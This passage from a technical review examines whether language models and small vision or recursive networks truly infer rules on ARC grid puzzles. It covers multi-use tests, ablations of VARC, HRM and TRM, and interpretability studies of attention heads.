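| Concept | Original ConceptARC | ConceptARC-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Center | 97.8% | 83.3% |
| Extend to boundary | 94.4% | 80.7% |
| Complete shape | 78.9% | 77.0% |
| Above and below | 93.3% | 73.4% |
| Order | 73.3% | 40.3% |
| Same and different | 95.6% | 36.3% |
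| Count | 91.1% | 33.3% |
| All 16 concepts | 86.7% | 63.5% |

Like most of the other models, Qwen did well on the new puzzles when the rule depended on position, and badly when the puzzle required counting objects or comparing them by size, shape or colour. Some of this weakness may come from difficulty reading the grid rather than finding the rule, because text breaks up objects that span several rows.

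Mondorf's team thinks the new puzzles are no harder than the old ones and suspects that some models had seen the originals. But remembered answers should have helped with every concept, and the drops were very uneven: Qwen's score fell by only 2 points on "complete shape" and by 58 on "count". The researchers point out that the original puzzles usually show a count as a separate bar, while the new ones draw it as coloured stripes over the input grid. The new counting puzzles may therefore be harder to answer, even for a model that counts correctly. Contamination could still account for part of the overall drop.

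### Potemkin understanding

Testing several uses of a rule addresses a different problem, which is that a model can explain a rule correctly and still fail to apply it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) names this problem after Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them. In the paper's example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, then filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word did not rhyme.

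Their argument is about why exams work for people. Human misunderstandings tend to be few and systematic. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few good questions will expose the mistake. To make this precise, let f(x) be 1 if a solver accepts x as a valid use of a concept and 0 if not, and let f* be the correct judgment. A keystone set S is a minimal set of questions for which:

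if f is a human interpretation and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A model has Potemkin understanding of a concept if it correctly answers every question in a test that would show that a person understands the concept, but gets at least one other question about it wrong. This can happen only if models misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't. One correct output on a grid puzzle may therefore be good evidence that a person has found the rule, but much weaker evidence that a model has.

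Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example and 40% when asked to edit one. They misclassified about 27% of examples, which the researchers reported as a 55% failure rate because they doubled the figure so that 100% would mean guessing. All seven models are now old. The team had no human comparison group and relied on its own judgment that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes.

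### Five uses of one rule

*PotARCin* brings this idea to grid puzzles. For each of the 400 public training puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a model sees the usual demonstrations and has to use the rule in five ways, each in a fresh session. The examples here are for "keep the largest object":

| Use | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Writes the rule as a Python program | A program that erases every object except the largest |
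| Classification | Judges whether each of five pairs follows the rule | 0 7 0 4 4 4 → 0 7 0 0 0 0 does not |
| Generation | Makes up a new pair | 9 9 0 1 0 0 → 9 9 0 0 0 0 |
| Editing | Repairs a faulty pair | 0 7 0 4 4 4 → 0 0 0 4 4 0 needs a final 4 in the output |
| Inversion | Finds an input that gives a specified output | 1 1 0 6 6 6 gives 0 0 0 6 6 6 |

Grading is automatic. A generator supplies new pairs, and a verifier program computes the correct output for any input grid, so it can check grids that the model created. The researchers found working verifiers for 394 of the puzzles among existing programs and wrote the other six.

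Some uses are much harder to pass than others. The model's program has to work on the original pairs and about 300 generated ones, while a reversed grid has to be right only once. Editing is lenient because the repaired grids can differ from the faulty ones in up to 70% of their cells, so a model could replace much of a difficult example with something easier. The researchers also noticed that models often passed generation and inversion with the simplest grids that would work.

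### Making faulty pairs

Classification and editing need pairs that look plausible but break the rule. The researchers made them in five ways and used the verifier to discard any that still followed the rule. The table shows how often GPT-5.4 accepted each kind as valid. P-ARC is a set of 50 new puzzles.

| Faulty pair | How the researchers made it | Accepted, ARC-AGI-1 | Accepted, P-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
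| Human error | Used a wrong grid made by a person | 8.2% | 47.2% |
| Colour flip | Recoloured a cell and the matching cells connected to it | 6.5% | 0% |
| Retrieval | Took a pair from another puzzle with a similar rule | 3.2% | 0% |
| Damaged verifier | Removed part of the program for the rule | 2.3% | 0% |
| Mismatch | Joined an input to the output of a different input | 1.9% | 3.3% |

Human errors were the hardest to spot, probably because people who get a puzzle wrong are often following a related rule. This is a problem for the test if that rule also fits all the demonstrations, because a model could then reasonably accept the wrong grid. The problem is most serious for P-ARC, where the puzzles' creators designed some of the errors and colleagues made the others while trying to solve the puzzles. It probably matters less for ARC-AGI-1, because when LeGris and colleagues traced a wrong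 grid to a rule, that rule rarely fitted every demonstration.

The classification score counts only puzzles on which the model judges all five pairs correctly. Since most pairs are faulty, a program that always answers "invalid" scores 19.1% on ARC-AGI-1 and 16.0% on P-ARC. All five models in the study scored well above this baseline on ARC-AGI-1. On P-ARC, Gemini 3.1 Pro (19.0%) and MiniMax M2.5 (14.0%) scored close to it, so their scores are no evidence that they could recognise the rule.

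### From one correct grid to five correct uses

The next table compares accuracy on the ordinary test grid with the share of puzzles on which a model passed all five uses, over two runs. The "expected" column gives the product of a model's five separate scores, which the study calls the independence baseline. It is the share we would expect if passing one use were independent of passing another.

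| Model | ARC-AGI-1: test grid | All five uses | Expected | P-ARC: test grid | All five uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 40.0% | 45% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 30.2% | 64% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 34.0% | 31% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% | 8.1% | 24% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% | 20.1% | 17% | 2% |

On ARC-AGI-1, the scores fall by 25 to 52 points and the ranking changes. Kimi K2.5 produced the fewest correct test grids but passed all five uses nearly twice as often as MiniMax M2.5, and about as often as Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi also wrote a working program for 64.5% of the puzzles, slightly more than the share of test grids it got right. A program that works on hundreds of inputs is good evidence that Kimi had found the rule, so some of its wrong grids were probably mistakes in applying it.

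Any score that requires five successes will be lower than a score that requires one. All five models scored above the independence baseline, so each model's successes on the five uses tend to fall on the same puzzles, as with Qwen's ten inputs. If GPT-5.4's failures had overlapped as much as possible, it would have passed all five uses on 73.6% of puzzles, its score on the hardest use. It actually passed all five on 46.6%, which is closer to the baseline. GPT-5.4 often failed one use of a rule while passing others, and puzzle difficulty alone doesn't explain that.

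We can't tell how low these scores are by human standards, because no group of people has taken the full test. A person who had a 90% chance of passing each use, independent of the others, would pass all five 59% of the time, about as often as Gemini. Many people who understand a puzzle also can't write a Python program for it.

The models mostly ran at low reasoning effort. Claude's score for all five uses fell from 37.6% to 21.8% when it was run once without a thinking budget. More effort might raise the scores considerably, and newer models might also do better.

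### Puzzles that models had not seen

The ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles are familiar to many models, so the researchers wrote P-ARC by hand, with a generator and a verifier for each puzzle. They estimate that it is harder than ARC-AGI-1 and easier than ARC-AGI-2. They showed each puzzle to at least one colleague, usually two or three, and kept it if someone solved it. This shows that the puzzles are solvable but gives little idea of how hard they are for people in general.

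No model passed all five uses on more than 8% of P-ARC puzzles. Claude's score for all five fell from 37.6% on ARC-AGI-1 to 8% on P-ARC. Some of that drop must come from harder puzzles, since its accuracy on the ordinary test grid also fell, from 87.6% to 64%. The five-use score fell much more in proportion, but multiplying five lower scores would produce a steep fall by itself, so this is weak evidence that the models found it especially hard to use unfamiliar rules flexibly. The scores are also too imprecise to rank the models, since each comes from only 100 evaluations. P-ARC is now public, so future models may have been trained on it.

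### Several uses or the same use again

A model might fail one of five tests just because it has five chances to make a mistake. The researchers examined this with 20 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five uses, leaving out the most trivial rules. GPT-5.4 failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when they repeated each of the five uses once, and in 20.2% when they repeated a single typical use five times. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 1.0 to 10.5 percentage points.

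The researchers take this as the main practical argument for testing several uses, but the evidence is weak. Without the generation tests, the two figures are nearly the same, at 15.0% and 14.4%.

Testing a rule in several uses can also expose more failures than repeating one use simply because the uses differ in difficulty. Suppose a model never fails one use and fails another half the time at random. Testing each use once exposes a failure 50% of the time. Testing a single use twice exposes a failure 37.5% of the time on average, because the rate is 0% for the first use and 75% for the second. The failures in this example don't show whether the model has the rule. Testing several uses is still sensible, because an experimenter seldom knows beforehand which one a model will find hardest.

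In a related experiment, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 ten new versions of the tests for the same 20 puzzles. It failed at least one version on 15 of the puzzles. But the programs it had written for the definition test never failed on up to 10,000 additional inputs. GPT-5.4 had evidently found rules that worked for these puzzles, but it sometimes failed when it had to infer and use them again in another form.

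### Contradicting a correct program

Because the definition test produces a program, the researchers could check whether a model's other answers agreed with it. They compared only cases where the program was right on the puzzle's demonstrations and test input. On ARC-AGI-1, the model's correct answers in other uses agreed with the program 99.1% of the time, but its wrong answers agreed only 21.1% of the time. *PotARCin* describes this as direct evidence of a failure like Potemkin understanding, in which models frequently contradict a rule they have written correctly.

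The 21.1% figure sounds worse than it is, because a correct program will disagree with a wrong answer almost by definition. The study's counts better show how often models contradict themselves. After writing a correct program for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, the models gave a wrong answer that contradicted it about 7% of the time when judging pairs, 10% when generating new ones and 5% when reversing the rule. On P-ARC, the overall rate was about 20%, but from far fewer cases.

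These contradictions are evidence against one explanation of the errors, that the model consistently followed an unintended rule. But they don't show that it failed to apply a rule it had worked out. Each use took place in a fresh session, so the model could not see its program and had to work out the rule again from the demonstrations. It may have found a different rule the second time, as o3 often did when Beger's team repeated the ConceptARC puzzles.

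An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving the model its own program and repeating the test. If the model then judged the pairs correctly, its original mistake probably came from inferring the rule a second time. If it still contradicted the program, the mistake would be in applying the rule.

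## Testing vision transformers and small networks trained on the puzzles

A language model can write a program, judge a pair of grids or explain a rule, so an experimenter can check one of its answers against another. A small network trained only on grid puzzles can only turn an input grid into an output grid, so the experimenter can't check it this way.

Such networks also train, by design, on the public ARC puzzles, and usually on the demonstrations from the puzzles they will be tested on. The rules allow this because the test outputs stay hidden, but it makes some of the earlier controls useless. For example, recolouring a puzzle reveals little about a network that has already trained on hundreds of recoloured copies.

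The experimenter knows every grid the network has seen, and can retrain it without some of those grids or with part of the network removed. When one of these networks answers, it usually receives only the test input and the puzzle's task embedding, so the experimenter only has to search that embedding and the weights for anything the network has learned about the rule.

### Failing with a million examples

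A network might fail a puzzle because it can't infer the rule from three demonstrations, or because it couldn't learn the rule from any number of them. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested the second possibility in *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus with Vision Transformers*. (This is a third Li, who worked on neither *MIRAGE* nor the study of program writing.) They used RE-ARC to make a million input-output pairs for each of the 400 public training puzzles, trained a separate small transformer for each puzzle, and tested it on 1,000 new grids.

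An ordinary vision transformer got 18% of the test grids right. A million examples would eliminate nearly every rival rule, so neither a shortage of examples nor ambiguity can explain that score. Many of the wrong outputs were the wrong size. Like a language model, the transformer received each grid as a single sequence of cells, and had to work out the columns from row lengths that varied between grids.

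The team then laid every grid out on a fixed two-dimensional frame, marked its edges, and gave each cell a horizontal and a vertical coordinate, which raised accuracy to 66%. Strengthening the position information and numbering each cell by the object it belonged to raised accuracy to 75%. This final version, ViTARC, solved at least 95% of the test grids for more than half of the puzzles. A standard image-processing program supplied the object numbers, so part of the abstraction came from the designers, but the object numbers helped less than the position information did.

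ViTARC's successes are weak evidence of rule induction, because each network was trained on only one puzzle and its test grids came from the same generator as its million training grids. The ordinary transformer's failure is more useful, because a network that can't learn a rule from a million examples will also fail with three. Its failure with three therefore doesn't measure how well it infers rules from little evidence.

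### VARC

Vision ARC, or VARC, is a vision transformer that does solve puzzles it has not trained on in advance. Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, treat each puzzle as a matter of turning one image into another. (This Hu is not the one who rebuilt the answer options in RAVEN.) The system works in four stages:

1. A network with 18 million parameters trains on the 400 public training puzzles, with about 1,000 extra pairs for each from RE-ARC. Each puzzle has its own task embedding.
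2. The system enlarges each grid by a random whole number and places it at a random spot on a canvas of 64×64 cells, which the network reads in 2×2 patches.
3. For a new puzzle, the system creates a random embedding and spends about 70 seconds on test-time training, using the demonstrations and 50 flipped, rotated or recoloured versions of the puzzle.
4. The network answers 510 differently presented copies of the test input, and the system submits the two most common answers.

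VARC scored 54.5% on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Combining it with a second kind of image network raised this to 60.4%, about the same as the 60.2% that Hu's team gives for the average person. On ARC-AGI-2, the scores were 8.3% and 11.1%. The best commercial models now do far better on both, but nobody outside their developers can retrain those models with a part missing. Hu's team did this with VARC:

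| Version of VARC | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full version, two attempts | 54.5% |
| No training on other puzzles | 26.4% |
| Training on 16 other puzzles | 43.1% |
| Training on 80 other puzzles | 49.6% |
| Training on 400 other puzzles, without RE-ARC's extra pairs | 31.5% |
| Full version, one attempt | 49.8% |
| One attempt from a single view of the test input | 35.9% |

The second row is good evidence that VARC can get a rule from the demonstrations. Each network started from random weights and saw only one puzzle and its altered copies, so it had no rules from other puzzles to recognise. Networks trained this way solved more than a quarter of the evaluation set.

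Practice on other puzzles then doubled the score, and the third row helps to explain how. Practising on 16 puzzles produced a net gain of 67 solved puzzles, about 60% of the gain from practising on 400. Sixteen puzzles can hardly contain the rules of 67 others, so the network must have learned something more general, perhaps how to copy a shape or continue a line. Going from 80 puzzles to 400 added only five more points, some of which could come from recognising practised rules.

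VARC's designers also deserve some of the credit. A person solving a puzzle has to decide which features are irrelevant, but VARC's designers decided in advance that position on the canvas and scale don't matter. They taught the network this by moving and enlarging the grids at random, which added about nine points.

The last two rows raise doubt about whether VARC applies its rules consistently. If a network has learned "keep the largest object", it should give the same answer wherever the grid sits on the canvas. But voting over many views raised the one-attempt score by 14 points, so the answers must have varied between views. If the errors are slips, as Hu and colleagues suggest, the wrong grids should differ from view to view instead of repeating the output of one unintended rule.

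A single example, chosen by the team, suggests that the votes can reflect real alternatives. In this puzzle, a red box turns blue if a blue line passes through it, but the test input includes a line that only touches a box, a case that none of the demonstrations shows. VARC's most common answer left the touched box red, and its second most common answer turned it blue. These answers match the two sensible readings of the rule.

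### Moving the rule into the task embedding

Deliège, Beger and colleagues (2026) found in *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks* that VARC's task embedding hardly matters after test-time training on a new puzzle. The embedding often stayed close to its random starting values, and fixing it at zero reduced accuracy only slightly. The 400 training puzzles share all their other weights, so for them only the embedding identifies which rule to apply. For a new puzzle, test-time training adjusts the other weights too, and whatever VARC learned about the puzzle was spread over 18 million weights.

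The team therefore froze the network and trained only the embedding, which is 512 numbers, or less than 0.01% of the model. A frozen network can't learn any new operations. It can solve the puzzle only if some setting of those 512 numbers makes it apply the right rule. In a third version, the team trained the embedding first, then froze it and trained the network. These are the scores with two attempts (Mini-ARC is a set of puzzles on 5×5 grids):

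| Puzzles | Everything trained together | Embedding only | Embedding first, then network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set | 53.8% | 17.2% | 55.2% |
| ConceptARC | 32.5% | 14.4% | 37.5% |
| Mini-ARC | 62.4% | 34.9% | 71.1% |

On ARC-AGI-1, the embedding alone reached about a third of the full score (and 13.0% with one attempt). For those puzzles, the network already had the operations it needed, and the demonstrations were enough to select them. This is a limited kind of rule induction, similar to a person choosing among rules they already know.

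The other two-thirds are harder to interpret. The network may have learned a new operation when its weights changed, or it may have fitted the demonstrations in a way that happened to work on one test input. The score would be the same in either case, and most ARC-AGI-1 puzzles have no second test input to help tell the two apart.

Researchers can also compare puzzles when the same frozen network produces every embedding. Deliège's team looked for the training puzzle closest to each evaluation puzzle, and the closest pair turned out to be the same puzzle, present in both sets under different names. One duplicate among 400 barely affects a score, but Chollet meant every puzzle to be unique, and this method is an easy way to look for overlap.

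The team also matched ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles to their nearest ConceptARC puzzles. In 36.3% of cases, the match had a concept that the researchers had assigned to the evaluation puzzle by hand. They give the chance level as about 6%, or one concept in 16. The result is less impressive than that comparison suggests, because they allowed up to three concepts for each puzzle, so a random match could be right as much as 19% of the time.

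### The right embedding and the wrong grid

ARC-AGI-1 has no official list of rules, so Deliège's team also made puzzles whose rules they knew. One set had 15 rules for moving or enlarging a single coloured cell. After training VARC on one puzzle for each rule, they fitted embeddings to 150 new puzzles that used the same rules. A simple classifier could then name the rule from the embedding every time. With ordinary test-time training, it was right 11.3% of the time, close to the 6.7% expected from guessing. (That comparison is a little harsh. When the classifier learned from embeddings made in the same way as the test ones, the figure rose to 39.2%.)

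These puzzles repeated rules from training, so the perfect score shows that the network recognised them. To test unfamiliar rules, the team used 121 puzzles in which a cell moves up to five places horizontally and up to five vertically. They trained VARC on some of the moves and fitted embeddings for the others. The network could usually perform a new move if its training had included at least two moves with the same horizontal distance as the new one and at least two with the same vertical distance. If it had been trained only on purely horizontal and purely vertical moves, it could not combine them.

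VARC also could not add distances in one experiment. It had learned to move a cell one place and three places to the right, but the team found no embedding that moved it four. Someone who understood the rule as "move right by n" could do this easily. VARC seems to have learned separate distances that it can recombine, which is more than a list of memorised moves but less than the general rule.

The version of VARC trained on ARC itself also did poorly on the moving puzzles, although they are far simpler than most of the ARC puzzles it can solve. With two attempts and only the embedding adjustable, it solved 19.8% of them. When all the weights could change, it solved every one.

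Another experiment separates finding a rule from carrying it out. The team trained VARC on 49 puzzles that only move a cell and eight that only recolour it, then tested it on 384 combinations of the two:

| | Correct grids | Nearest practised recolouring is the right one |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding only | 0% | 100% |
| Everything trained together | 99.95% | 13.3% (chance is 12.5%) |

The first version failed completely at producing the correct grids, and the second was nearly perfect. The embeddings give the opposite ranking. In 83% of the combinations, the two practised puzzles closest to the first version's embedding were the right move and the right recolouring. Deliège and colleagues conclude that this version identified the rule but could not carry it out, because the frozen network had never learned to move and recolour a cell at once.

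This is probably right about the component rules, but it doesn't quite establish that the embedding holds the combined rule. Training adjusts the embedding to reduce errors in the output, and moving it towards either "shift right" or "turn red" may remove some of them. The embedding could therefore end up near both without combining them into a rule the network could use. A further test would be to train the network on some of the combinations and see whether embeddings for the others then start to work.

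In VARC, the weights can encode a puzzle's rule in place of the embedding. Some other designs are meant to keep the rule in one place. The Latent Program Network, from *Searching Latent Program Spaces* (2024), represents the rule as a point in a space of possible programs and searches that space at test time. *Compositional Generalization Through Gradient Search in Nonparametric Latent Space* describes a newer model that also refines its representation of the hidden rule while solving a puzzle. These designs make the rule easier to locate, but an experimenter still has to test whether it holds for new inputs.

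### Three examples or twenty-four

ConceptARC-100 provides ten new inputs for each of its 1,600 puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues trained VARC on it from scratch, using only the three demonstrations of each puzzle. They left out test-time training, altered copies and voting to see what the network itself could learn. They then repeated the training with 24 examples per puzzle and tested on the same inputs.

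| | Test inputs solved | Puzzles with all ten solved |
|---|---|---|
| VARC, 3 examples | 17.6% | 2.0% |
| VARC, 24 examples | 77.4% | 58.3% |
| TRM (described below), 3 examples | 7.4% | 0.1% |

VARC's correct answers are mostly scattered across puzzles when it has three examples, but they cluster on particular puzzles when it has 24, as expected if it has a reliable rule for many of them. With 24 examples, it solved all ten inputs for 58.3% of puzzles, compared with about 8% if its successes had been independent (0.774¹⁰). That share is also more than twice what Qwen3.5-27B solved completely from three demonstrations.

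VARC can learn rules that hold across many inputs, but it seems to need more demonstrations than the puzzles provide. People who checked the puzzles judged that three demonstrations were enough to determine the rule in nearly every case, so a solver that chooses among sensible rules should gain little from 21 more demonstrations. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that with three examples the network learns partial rules or shortcuts, and its scattered successes fit that explanation well.

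VARC may instead have improved because it learned more about grids in general. It started with no knowledge of objects, containers or lines, and had to learn about them from the same grids that taught it the rules. Giving it 24 examples per puzzle also raised the total from 4,800 pairs to 38,400. With more general knowledge of grids, it might have needed only three examples of any particular rule. Hu's results make this plausible, since extra examples of the training puzzles helped VARC greatly with other puzzles.

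An experimenter could separate the two explanations by giving VARC 24 examples for each of 1,400 puzzles and three for each of the remaining 200. If accuracy on the 200 rose close to 77%, the network had lacked general knowledge. If it stayed near 18%, the network needs many examples of each rule. Runs with six and twelve examples would also show whether accuracy jumps or climbs gradually.

Comparing VARC with Qwen on this benchmark is awkward for the same reason. Qwen had three demonstrations of each rule but an enormous amount of earlier training, while VARC had eight times as many demonstrations and no earlier training. Chollet's definition of intelligence counts both advantages, but there is no agreed way to weigh them against each other.

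### What drives the small recursive networks

In June 2025, Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient, a company in Singapore, released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has 27 million parameters and scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1. Its brain-inspired design combines a slow module for planning with a fast one for details, and an outer loop feeds the result back through the network to refine it. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, simplified this to a single module with seven million parameters. It scored about 45% and, according to ARC Prize, won the first prize for papers in the 2025 competition.

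Both results encouraged the idea that small networks can infer a rule by reasoning in loops. Two groups tested this by removing parts of the systems. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* covers the first network, and *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) covers one released version of the second.

| Network | Change | Effect on accuracy |
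|---|---|---|
| HRM | Ordinary transformer in place of the two modules | About 5 points lower at most |
| HRM | One pass instead of eight through the outer loop | About half the score |
| HRM | Training on the evaluation puzzles only | 41% to 31% |
| HRM | 300 altered copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Almost none |
| TRM | One view of the test input instead of a vote over 1,000 | 40.0% to 29.3% |
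| TRM | Stopping after the first of four recursion steps | 40.5% to 38.3% |
| TRM | Blank or random puzzle identifier | 40.0% to 0% |

The two-module design contributed little. The outer loop helped much more, mainly during training. When limited to a single pass, an HRM trained with up to 16 passes scored more than 15 points higher than one trained without refinement. Extra passes when answering added much less. TRM reached 94% of its final score after one step. These networks may benefit from learning to correct their own drafts, but there is little sign that they work towards a rule step by step when they answer.

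ARC Prize trained HRM only on the demonstrations of the 400 evaluation puzzles, without the 560 other puzzles it normally uses, and HRM still scored 31%. Based on this experiment, ARC Prize reports that most of HRM's performance comes from memorising solutions to the puzzles in the test. That wording is misleading, because HRM never sees the test outputs, and memorised demonstrations would not produce the right output for a new input. ARC Prize also says that training encodes a program for the puzzle in the network's weights, which is a better description.

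HRM's 31% agrees fairly well with two other results. VARC solved 26.4% without training on other puzzles, and CompressARC, which also starts untrained on each puzzle, solved 20%. Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, gave CompressARC only 76,000 parameters and designed it to find the puzzle's most compact description, which applies a preference for short rules without writing a program. HRM had a small advantage because it trained on all the evaluation puzzles together and could transfer something from one to another. Still, three very different networks solved between a fifth and a third of the puzzles with little or no training on other rules, so pattern matching against practised rules is a poor explanation for that share of ARC-AGI-1.

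### Removing the puzzle's identifier

TRM's score in the table falls to zero without the right identifier. Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that the network may work like a lookup table, in which the identifier retrieves a stored program for the puzzle. They present this only as a hypothesis because they didn't examine the network's internal states.

HRM and TRM don't receive the demonstrations as input when they solve a test grid. The identifier's embedding is their only link to what they learned from the demonstrations. Without it, a network has no indication of which transformation to apply, so it would fail even if it had learned a perfect rule for every puzzle. The score of zero without the identifier is therefore consistent with both stored rules and stored answers. It does rule out one shortcut, because a network that could predict outputs from the test inputs alone would have scored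 above zero.

These networks must train again for each new puzzle before they can use its identifier, whereas a person who has learned to solve grid puzzles can start on a new one immediately. HRM's developers told the Foundation that giving the network the other demonstrations directly worked well on larger sets of puzzles, but that identifiers worked much better on ARC, which has few examples.

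Roye-Azar's team gave each test input an identifier from another puzzle, chosen at random, and checked only whether the output was right for the original puzzle. They could have learned more by also comparing the output with what the other puzzle's rule would produce. Suppose the network receives the row 0 7 0 4 4 4 from "keep the largest object" with an identifier from a puzzle about mirroring. If it outputs 4 4 4 0 7 0, the identifier carries a rule that works on unfamiliar grids. If it produces nonsense for most such swaps, what it has stored probably works only on grids like those it trained on. The test needs swaps where the other puzzle's rule can apply to the grid, since a rule about boxes can't apply to a grid without any.

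### High scores on familiar problems

The recursive networks have improved since. In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) retrained HRM, TRM and a later related model, URM, with the same data and scoring. They also built a 13.6-million-parameter model that limits how much each pass can change the network's internal state. On ARC-AGI-1, with two attempts, HRM scored 40.3%, TRM 44.6%, URM 53.3% and the new model 59.5%. Like ARC Prize, the team found no general benefit from separate slow and fast modules.

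A network without recursion scored 33.5%, 26 points below the new model. This is consistent with the Foundation's finding that an ordinary transformer nearly matched HRM, because the Foundation kept the outer loop around its transformer. The new model also had a better training method, so the gap can't be attributed to recursion alone.

The team's arithmetic test is more informative about rules than any of these scores. Each problem gives some numbers and a result, and the network has to fill in the missing operations. For example, given 3, 4, 2 and the result 14, it could add the first two numbers and multiply the sum by the third. The training problems had results from 0 to 101, and the hardest test problems had results from 102 to 201, where the same rules of arithmetic apply.

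Shakhvalieva and colleagues trained several versions of their model that differed only in which recursive steps the training signal passed through. One version solved 99.6% of the problems in the familiar range and 17.9% in the unfamiliar one. Another solved 96.3% and 71.2%, respectively. Anyone who tested only on familiar results would have chosen the first version and missed that its method mostly failed above 101.

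ARC's evaluation puzzles differ from its training puzzles, but nobody has labelled which ones need an unfamiliar rule, so a score of 59.5% combines results on familiar and unfamiliar rules. Researchers could use generators to make new puzzles that separate the two, as Deliège's team did for moves.

### Which controls to run, and in what order

The sequence below starts with controls that can make the later steps unnecessary. Searching an embedding for a rule is pointless if the network could not learn that rule from any number of examples, or can solve the puzzle without it because the test input reveals the answer.

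| Control | If the network succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Train it on thousands of examples of one rule | It can learn the rule, so a failure with three examples is informative | Failures on the puzzle are no evidence about induction |
| 2. Blank out the identifier or embedding | The test input gives the answer away, or the rule is in the weights | The network needs what the embedding carries, which may be a rule or stored answers |
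| 3. Train it on the puzzle's demonstrations alone | It did not need practice on other rules | It needs general skills or practised rules; try adding a few unrelated puzzles |
| 4. Use one view of the test input, without voting | Its answer does not depend on the vote | Compare the wrong grids across views to separate slips from an unintended rule |
| 5. Test many new inputs, including sizes and positions outside the training range | It has a rule that holds beyond its examples | It has a narrower rule, or relies on resemblance, unless larger grids are simply harder for it |
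| 6. Freeze the network and fit only the embedding | The rule is within reach of operations it already had | It needs a new operation, or can't combine the ones it has |
| 7. Give it another puzzle's embedding | If it applies the other puzzle's rule, the embedding selects a rule | The embedding may work only with its own puzzle's grids |

The second control can mislead when applied to VARC. After ordinary test-time training, VARC does nearly as well with a blank embedding because its weights already encode the puzzle. An experimenter who saw little change might wrongly conclude that the test inputs reveal the answers. Running the same network before it has trained on the demonstrations would show whether they do.

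## Looking for rules inside the model

Besides examining a model's outputs, such as grids, stated rules and programs, researchers who have its weights can record the numbers it computes while it works on a puzzle. They can look for a representation of the rule in those numbers, then change that representation and see whether the answer changes.

By Hahn and Chater's standard, a model follows a rule only if it represents the rule and uses that representation. To look for a representation, researchers compare the model's internal states on many puzzles. If the model represents the rule, puzzles with the same rule should produce similar states even when their colours and layouts differ, and a simple classifier trained on some of the states should be able to identify the rule from the rest. To find out whether the model uses the representation, researchers have to intervene by copying a state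 from one puzzle into another (called patching), switching off part of the model, or adding a list of numbers to its state to steer the answer.

Each method can mislead on its own. A classifier may detect information that the model carries but never uses. An intervention may change the model's answer for reasons unrelated to any rule. If a model is about to answer "blue" and a researcher copies its final state into a run on another puzzle, that run will answer "blue" too, because the copied state contained the answer, whether or not it also contained a rule.

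### Induction heads

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each with its own attention heads. The best-understood kind is the induction head, which finds an earlier place where the current token appeared and copies whatever came next. After 7 4 2 9 7, for example, it predicts 4.

Induction heads are the clearest known mechanism for matching sequences. If a row of the test input also appeared in a demonstration, an induction head could help the model copy the matching output row. It would not help with the row 0 7 0 4 4 4 if nothing like it had appeared before. An induction head applies one fixed rule learned in training, that what followed last time will follow again. Despite its name, it does not infer a rule from the demonstrations.

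### Three steps on an ABA pattern

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied a pattern that this kind of copying can't complete. Each prompt had a few examples made of random word fragments:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | iac | ilege | iac |
| Example 2 | ptest | yi | ptest |
| To complete | ks | ixe | ? |

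The rule is ABA, so the answer is *ks*. An induction head has no earlier case to copy, because *ixe* has not appeared before. Other prompts followed the rule ABB, in which the second fragment repeats. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B still got 95% of these problems right after two examples.

Yang's team found evidence that the model does this in three steps, each with its own attention heads:

1. In the early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" compare the third fragment of each example with the two before it. They pass on its role, which is A if it matches the first fragment and B if it matches the second.
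2. In the middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" look back from the end of the prompt to the third place in each example. They find A both times and predict that A comes next.
3. In the late layers, "retrieval heads" find the fragment that has role A in the unfinished example and output it.

To test the first two steps, the team needed to change the role without changing the fragments. They used pairs of prompts like these:

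| Prompt | Rule | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest, ks ixe | ABA | ks |
| ilege iac iac, yi ptest ptest, ixe ks | ABB | ks |

The examples end in the same fragments in both prompts, and the prompts have the same answer, so copying a state from the second prompt to the first should change nothing if the state contains only fragments. If it contains the role, copying it should turn A into B and make the model prefer *ixe*. Yang's team found early and middle heads that had this effect. This is strong evidence because *ixe* is the wrong answer to both original prompts, so the copied state can't have supplied it.

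In the third step, the team kept the rule the same and swapped the last two fragments. Copying the output of certain late heads then changed which fragment the model favored.

The heads were also necessary. When Yang and colleagues switched off the highest-scoring heads of any of the three kinds, the probability of the correct answer soon fell to zero. When they switched off low-scoring heads from the same layers instead, they had to remove almost every head in the model to get the same result.

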